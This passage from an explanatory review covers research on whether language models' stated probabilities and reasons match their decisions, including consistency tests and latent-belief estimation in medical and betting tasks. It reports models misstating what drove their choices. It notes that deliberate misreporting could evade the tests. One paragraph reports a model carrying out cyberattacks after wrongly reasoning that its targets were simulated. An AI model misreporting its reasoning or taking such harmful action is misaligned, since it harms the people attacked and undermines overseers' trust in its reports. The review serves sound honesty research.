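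On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the attribute inferred to drive their choices only 61.0% of the time. They weren't naming attributes at random, since they named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, in at most 0.3% of cases when the researchers substituted it for durability.

Some mismatches may be harmless. In the example above, a model that named efficacy would be wrong about this choice but right about what it usually weighs most. Mismatches were also much more common when two attributes contributed almost equally, with a rate of 42% in the quarter of cases with the closest contributions and 11% in the quarter with the clearest leader.

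Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 mismatches and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the formula had identified as the driver changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The formula usually identified what had influenced the model better than the model did. This is the best evidence of misreporting among these experiments, though it concerns reasons rather than credences and gives no sign that the models meant to mislead anyone. They may have had no access to what drove their choices and only guessed at a plausible reason.

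### Trusting people, betting on algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared the trust models stated with the trust they revealed in a bet. The main results, from mid-2024, cover eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet. The models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending music. On average, every model rated the human higher, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 8B).

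For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with what had actually happened. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model had to bet $100 on which would do better next. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better predictor would have chosen each equally often. But the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. Even for heart disease, where they favoured the algorithm least, they chose it in 53% of trials and the human in 35%, with no preference in the rest.

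Although evidence about a particular predictor can properly outweigh a general opinion about whom to trust, the track records were balanced, so any trust in humans that carried over should have tilted the bets towards the human. The models' utilities don't explain the result either, since the bet was worth the same whichever predictor they backed. Each prompt seems instead to have drawn out a different learned pattern, with a question about trust evoking people's usual suspicion of algorithms and a table of predictions evoking a preference for them. If so, the models may not have had a single level of trust that they could misreport in either answer.

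*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often carried out a cyberattack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. During the task, however, it frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

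## Can one hidden degree of belief explain both reports and decisions?

Pal and colleagues counted a bet as inconsistent when it went against the probability the model had stated. This treats a single reply as the model's belief and assumes that the model adopted the utilities in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids the assumption about utilities by setting out tests that work whatever the model's utilities are. Smolin and Wilder infer a model's belief from several replies, not just one, and check whether it predicts the model's other replies.

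### Two tests of a stated probability

Suppose a doctor states each patient's chance of being ill and separately decides whom to treat. If the stated chance is the belief behind her decisions, her records should pass two tests.

- Sufficiency: among patients for whom she states the same chance, those she treats should be ill as often as those she doesn't. Her figure should already contain everything she knows about who is ill.
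- Monotonicity: as the stated chance rises, her choices should shift in one direction. If she treats more patients at 60% than at 30%, she shouldn't treat fewer at 90%.

| | Treated at a stated 30% | Treated at 60% | Treated at 90% | Ill among the treated at 30% | Ill among the untreated at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Evans | 20% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Dr Ford | 20% | 60% | 95% | 70% | 20% |
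| Dr Gray | 20% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

Dr Evans passes both tests. Dr Ford fails the sufficiency test, because her decisions depend on something her figures leave out. Her figures are still calibrated, since 20% × 70% + 80% × 20% is 30%. Dr Gray fails the monotonicity test, and no fixed utilities could explain why he treats most readily in the middle of the range.

The sufficiency test would also catch the doctor who told ten patients that each had a 30% chance of being ill, although she knew which three were. A calibration check would miss this because 30% of the patients were in fact ill, but if she treats only those three, her choices show that she knew more than she reported.

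Monotonicity is harder to check with more than two options. A doctor who can also defer might mostly rule the disease out at low figures, defer at middling ones and diagnose it at high ones, so deferral rises and then falls. The test is therefore whether some scoring of the options makes the average score rise with the figure. For example, the doctor might choose "healthy", "defer" and "ill" 80%, 20% and 0% of the time at low figures, 30%, 60% and 10% at middling ones, and 0%, 30% and 70% at high ones. With scores of 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "ill", the averages are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.85, so the doctor passes.

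### What passing and failing prove

Real agents don't switch sharply from one action to another at a threshold, so the tests allow for agents that are only nearly rational. Such an agent sets the probabilities of its actions to maximize

expected utility − C(probabilities of the actions)

where C is any strictly convex function. One choice of C gives an agent that usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't, with mistakes rarer when more is at stake. Another gives an agent that dislikes departing from its default behaviour, like a model trained with the penalty described earlier. The utility can depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If it could depend on everything else about the case, an agent that simply wanted to do whatever it did would fit any data.

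The paper proves that the data satisfy both conditions if and only if some nearly rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would produce the same combination of statements, choices and outcomes. The conditions are sufficient even if C is convex but not strictly convex. No stricter test is possible with the same data without assumptions about the utilities or a look inside the model.

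But a model that passes the tests may not hold the belief it states. The doctor who knew which three patients were ill could hide this by treating all ten. The paper concedes that its tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. The tests detect misreporting only when the agent's private knowledge affects its choices.

Failing the sufficiency test doesn't prove concealment either. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray, states a probability, forgets the case, and looks again before deciding on treatment. Each look may catch something the other missed, so her decision may carry information that her stated probability lacks, even though she was sincere both times. The models in the study were in a similar position, because the researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that neither would influence the other. When the researchers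 repeated a question about the same patient, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

### Four medical tasks

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and each model received every case five times. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

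All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated how much a decision reveals about the outcome once the stated probability is known. This quantity is zero for an agent that passes, and it was reliably above zero for every pair. To see how much this mattered, they also trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability, with and without the decision. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the program's squared error.

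| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

The reduction was reliably above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. The researchers describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average but not for heart disease, where every model's decisions contained a good deal of information that was missing from its stated probabilities. The failures remained after the researchers recalibrated those probabilities, so poor calibration wasn't the cause.

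On the monotonicity test, nine of the 16 pairs clearly passed, six were borderline and one, Llama-4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes. A model that makes nearly the same choice for everyone would produce results like these, because its decisions would add almost no information and there would be no shift to detect. The two tests can also disagree. On crying infants, Llama-4 Scout had the largest margin of any pair on the monotonicity test, but its decisions also revealed more beyond its stated probabilities than in any other pair.

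Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with the probability axioms. Suppose a model gives a patient of unknown age a 40% chance of being over 70. If it puts the chance of heart disease at 50% when the patient is over 70 and 20% otherwise, it should put the overall chance at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%. The models' probabilities generally departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical program's did.

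### Showing a model its own number

If a stated probability already guides a model's decisions, putting it in the prompt should change little. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same tasks and models. The researchers first treated the stated probabilities as beliefs and inferred the relative penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices. These penalties accounted for between 61% of decisions (Llama-4 Scout) and 82% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning). The models' stated penalties accounted for only 24% to 60%, though the comparison favours the inferred penalties because the researchers fitted them to the decisions.

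When the prompt included the probability that the model had given in another conversation, beliefs and inferred penalties together explained 85% to 100% of decisions. The prompt was meant to change only the belief, but it also changed the inferred penalties. The models became more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. Giving them the correct probabilities had a similar effect, and the researchers could predict how much this would improve decisions only after they accounted for the change in penalties.

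### Sixteen replies and one number

Smolin and Wilder treat every reply, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of what the model believes. They assume that in each case the model has one latent belief z, a number between 0 and 1, and that its replies are related to each other only through z. If that is roughly right, it should be possible to estimate z from some of the replies and use it to predict the rest.

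They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
- judging whether a player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion
- forecasting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result

For each case, the model answered 16 prompts, reasoning before each answer. One prompt asked for a probability, one for a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range that contained the probability. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 expressed four decision thresholds in three ways each. In the kidney task, for example, a model might have to:

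- screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%
- screen or not, given that a missed case costs four times as much as a needless screening
- take or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise

These lead to the same choice for anyone who maximizes expected payoff. For a bet that gains r points or loses 1, the doctor's formula from the first section, with a benefit of r and a harm of 1, gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). When r is 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

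The statistical model connecting z to the replies is simple. Stated probabilities scatter around z, which puts z on the same scale as the model's own figures. For a yes-or-no decision with threshold t,

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

where the odds of a probability x are x/(1 − x), and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply the agent switches. With a threshold of 20% and a β of 3, an agent acts 8% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.2 and 83% of the time when it is 0.3. With a β of 1, the figures are 31%, 50% and 63%. Because β is positive, the formula builds in monotonicity. In the main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimated t from each kind of decision instead of assuming that the model used the threshold in the prompt.

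### How well does the number predict?

They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026), Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was the cheapest of the series. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

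On cases set aside for testing, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Weaker models were much less predictable.

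Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the formula could predict kinds of decisions it hadn't been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three wordings and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally predicted decisions where both the wording and the domain were new. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with an AUROC close to 1, but those for weaker models got significantly worse. This is better evidence of a shared belief than the main result, because the formula can't just be capturing how a model responds to a particular prompt.

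Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference, and neither did a more flexible link between z and the decisions. This supports a single degree of belief. However, all 16 prompts for a case concerned the same event, so there was little for a second belief to explain. A trait such as general caution would show up in the thresholds rather than in a second hidden number.

A single stated probability captured most of the information. For example, if all the other replies together rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87%, the stated probability recovers 37 of the 40 points above chance, or about 93% of the predictive power. The measured share was over 90% for the best models, so their users lose little by just asking for a number. For weak models, the underlying belief was less predictive, and the stated probability summarized it less well.

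These results look much better than those in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment. The models' strength may be one reason, but the models here also reasoned before every answer and bet without seeing a market price that could have changed their beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder also applied a version of the sufficiency test, which checks whether a decision gives any information about the true outcome beyond what z gives. For highly capable models, relative violations were below 5%. A belief inferred from many replies should do better on this test than a single noisy report. But they estimated z from all 16 replies, including the decision being tested, which may have made the test easier to pass.

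### The same odds in different words

A model could rank cases consistently without representing anything like a probability. A vague sense that a patient sounds ill would raise its stated probability and make it more likely to screen and to bet, but wouldn't ensure that it started screening at a probability of 20% when told to. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the value of z at which each model was as likely to act as not.

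GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to those in the prompts. The thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off and depended on the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This reluctance to bet may be a dislike of risk rather than a mistake, but these effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be said to have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. Such a model's degrees of belief would be higher for more likely outcomes but wouldn't show whether an outcome's probability is above a given threshold, which is a serious fault for a user who has set one. All the thresholds in the study were 33.3% or lower, so it is unclear whether strong models also follow high thresholds.

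Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found larger faults in six small models, three sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The models stated a probability and chose an action in the same reply. For instance, they estimated how likely a student was to drop out and decided whether to offer extra support. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. When Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models reasoned before answering, this fell to between 5% and 8%.

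The stated probabilities also changed when payoffs appeared in the prompt, though the cost of tutoring has no bearing on whether a student will drop out. The researchers removed the part of this change due to sampling noise by subtracting squares. For example, if a probability moved by 20 points on average and noise alone would move it by 12, the excess is √(20² − 12²), or 16 points. When the models answered without reasoning, the measured excess was 16 to 24 points. We would expect a shift with the stakes under Kumaran's commitment account, but the published measure gives only the size of the shift, not whether confidence fell as the penalty for errors rose.

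The researchers then trained the models on their own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions that followed from them. This reduced both faults, but unfamiliar material affected the two faults differently. In the models trained to answer without reasoning, new ways of describing the payoffs raised the rate of wrong decisions but increased the shift in stated probabilities by at most 2 points. New subjects doubled or tripled that shift, but decisions followed from the stated probabilities about as well as before. Keeping a belief steady and using it to weigh payoffs therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

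### Does the belief belong to the model or to one run of it?

A model's weights, the settings fixed by training, stay the same across conversations while the text changes. A belief could belong to the weights or to a single run, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder tested this by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times without settling on a number, then asking for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. The 30 cases gave 750 answers per model and domain. If the weights alone determined a model's belief about a case, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. But the shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about a given case.

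They also collected all 16 replies after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Replies from one run helped predict decisions in another run on the same case, so runs on the same case have something in common. Replies from the same run as the decision usually predicted it better, sometimes much better.

This makes it risky to average over runs. Suppose half of a model's runs conclude that a patient has a 10% chance of disease and the other half conclude 90%. The average, 50%, describes none of the runs, and a model that screens patients above a threshold of 33.3% would screen this one in half of them. Someone who wants to know what a particular agent will do should ask it in that conversation, after it has reasoned. The answer may also go out of date. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, warn that a model's beliefs may silently change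 as text builds up during long use.

The distinction also helps explain why Filbry and colleagues found many contradictions between separate chats and few within one. Each chat is a separate run, and probabilities from two runs need not add up to 100% even if each run is coherent.

### From single choices to longer tasks

Every problem in Smolin and Wilder's study had one unknown with two possible values, and the model made one choice at a time. An agent that writes software or runs a business has beliefs about many things at once, and its early actions affect what it learns later. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks to future work.

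In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, make a sequence of moves through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to estimate the model's position from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is how much less valuable a move is than the best move, given the probes' estimate of the position. The gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move before any reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning, even though the probes' estimates had become less certain. They conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

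The measurements are too rough to support a strong conclusion. The prompt showed the whole grid, including the model's position, so the uncertainty may have come from the probe rather than the model. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while chance accuracy with four possible moves is about 25%. If the values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on a belief. Clearer evidence of a gap between reports and decisions comes from three moves in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

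### Is prediction enough for belief?

Smolin and Wilder's test appeals most to interpretationists, who think that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk, printed it and recommended screening above any threshold the user typed in would pass the test almost perfectly. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone who denies that a spreadsheet believes anything can accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

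Prediction is also meaningful only under some restrictions. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour, so there has to be some standard for how an agent's beliefs ought to relate to its actions. The study's standard is demanding because a single number, z, has to account for 16 replies through simple formulas, but lenient because z doesn't have to be accurate or consistent with the model's beliefs about other events.

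A model's internals could provide evidence that its behaviour can't, but researchers disagree about how much. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards and found that shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour, but that the probes' readings were only moderately coherent. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile to rely on alone.

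The gap matters most for honesty. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their results support tests of lying such as MASK, which rely on models having beliefs that their statements can contradict. But if a model settled on a false figure and kept to it in all 16 replies, that figure would become its latent belief, and its decisions would confirm it.
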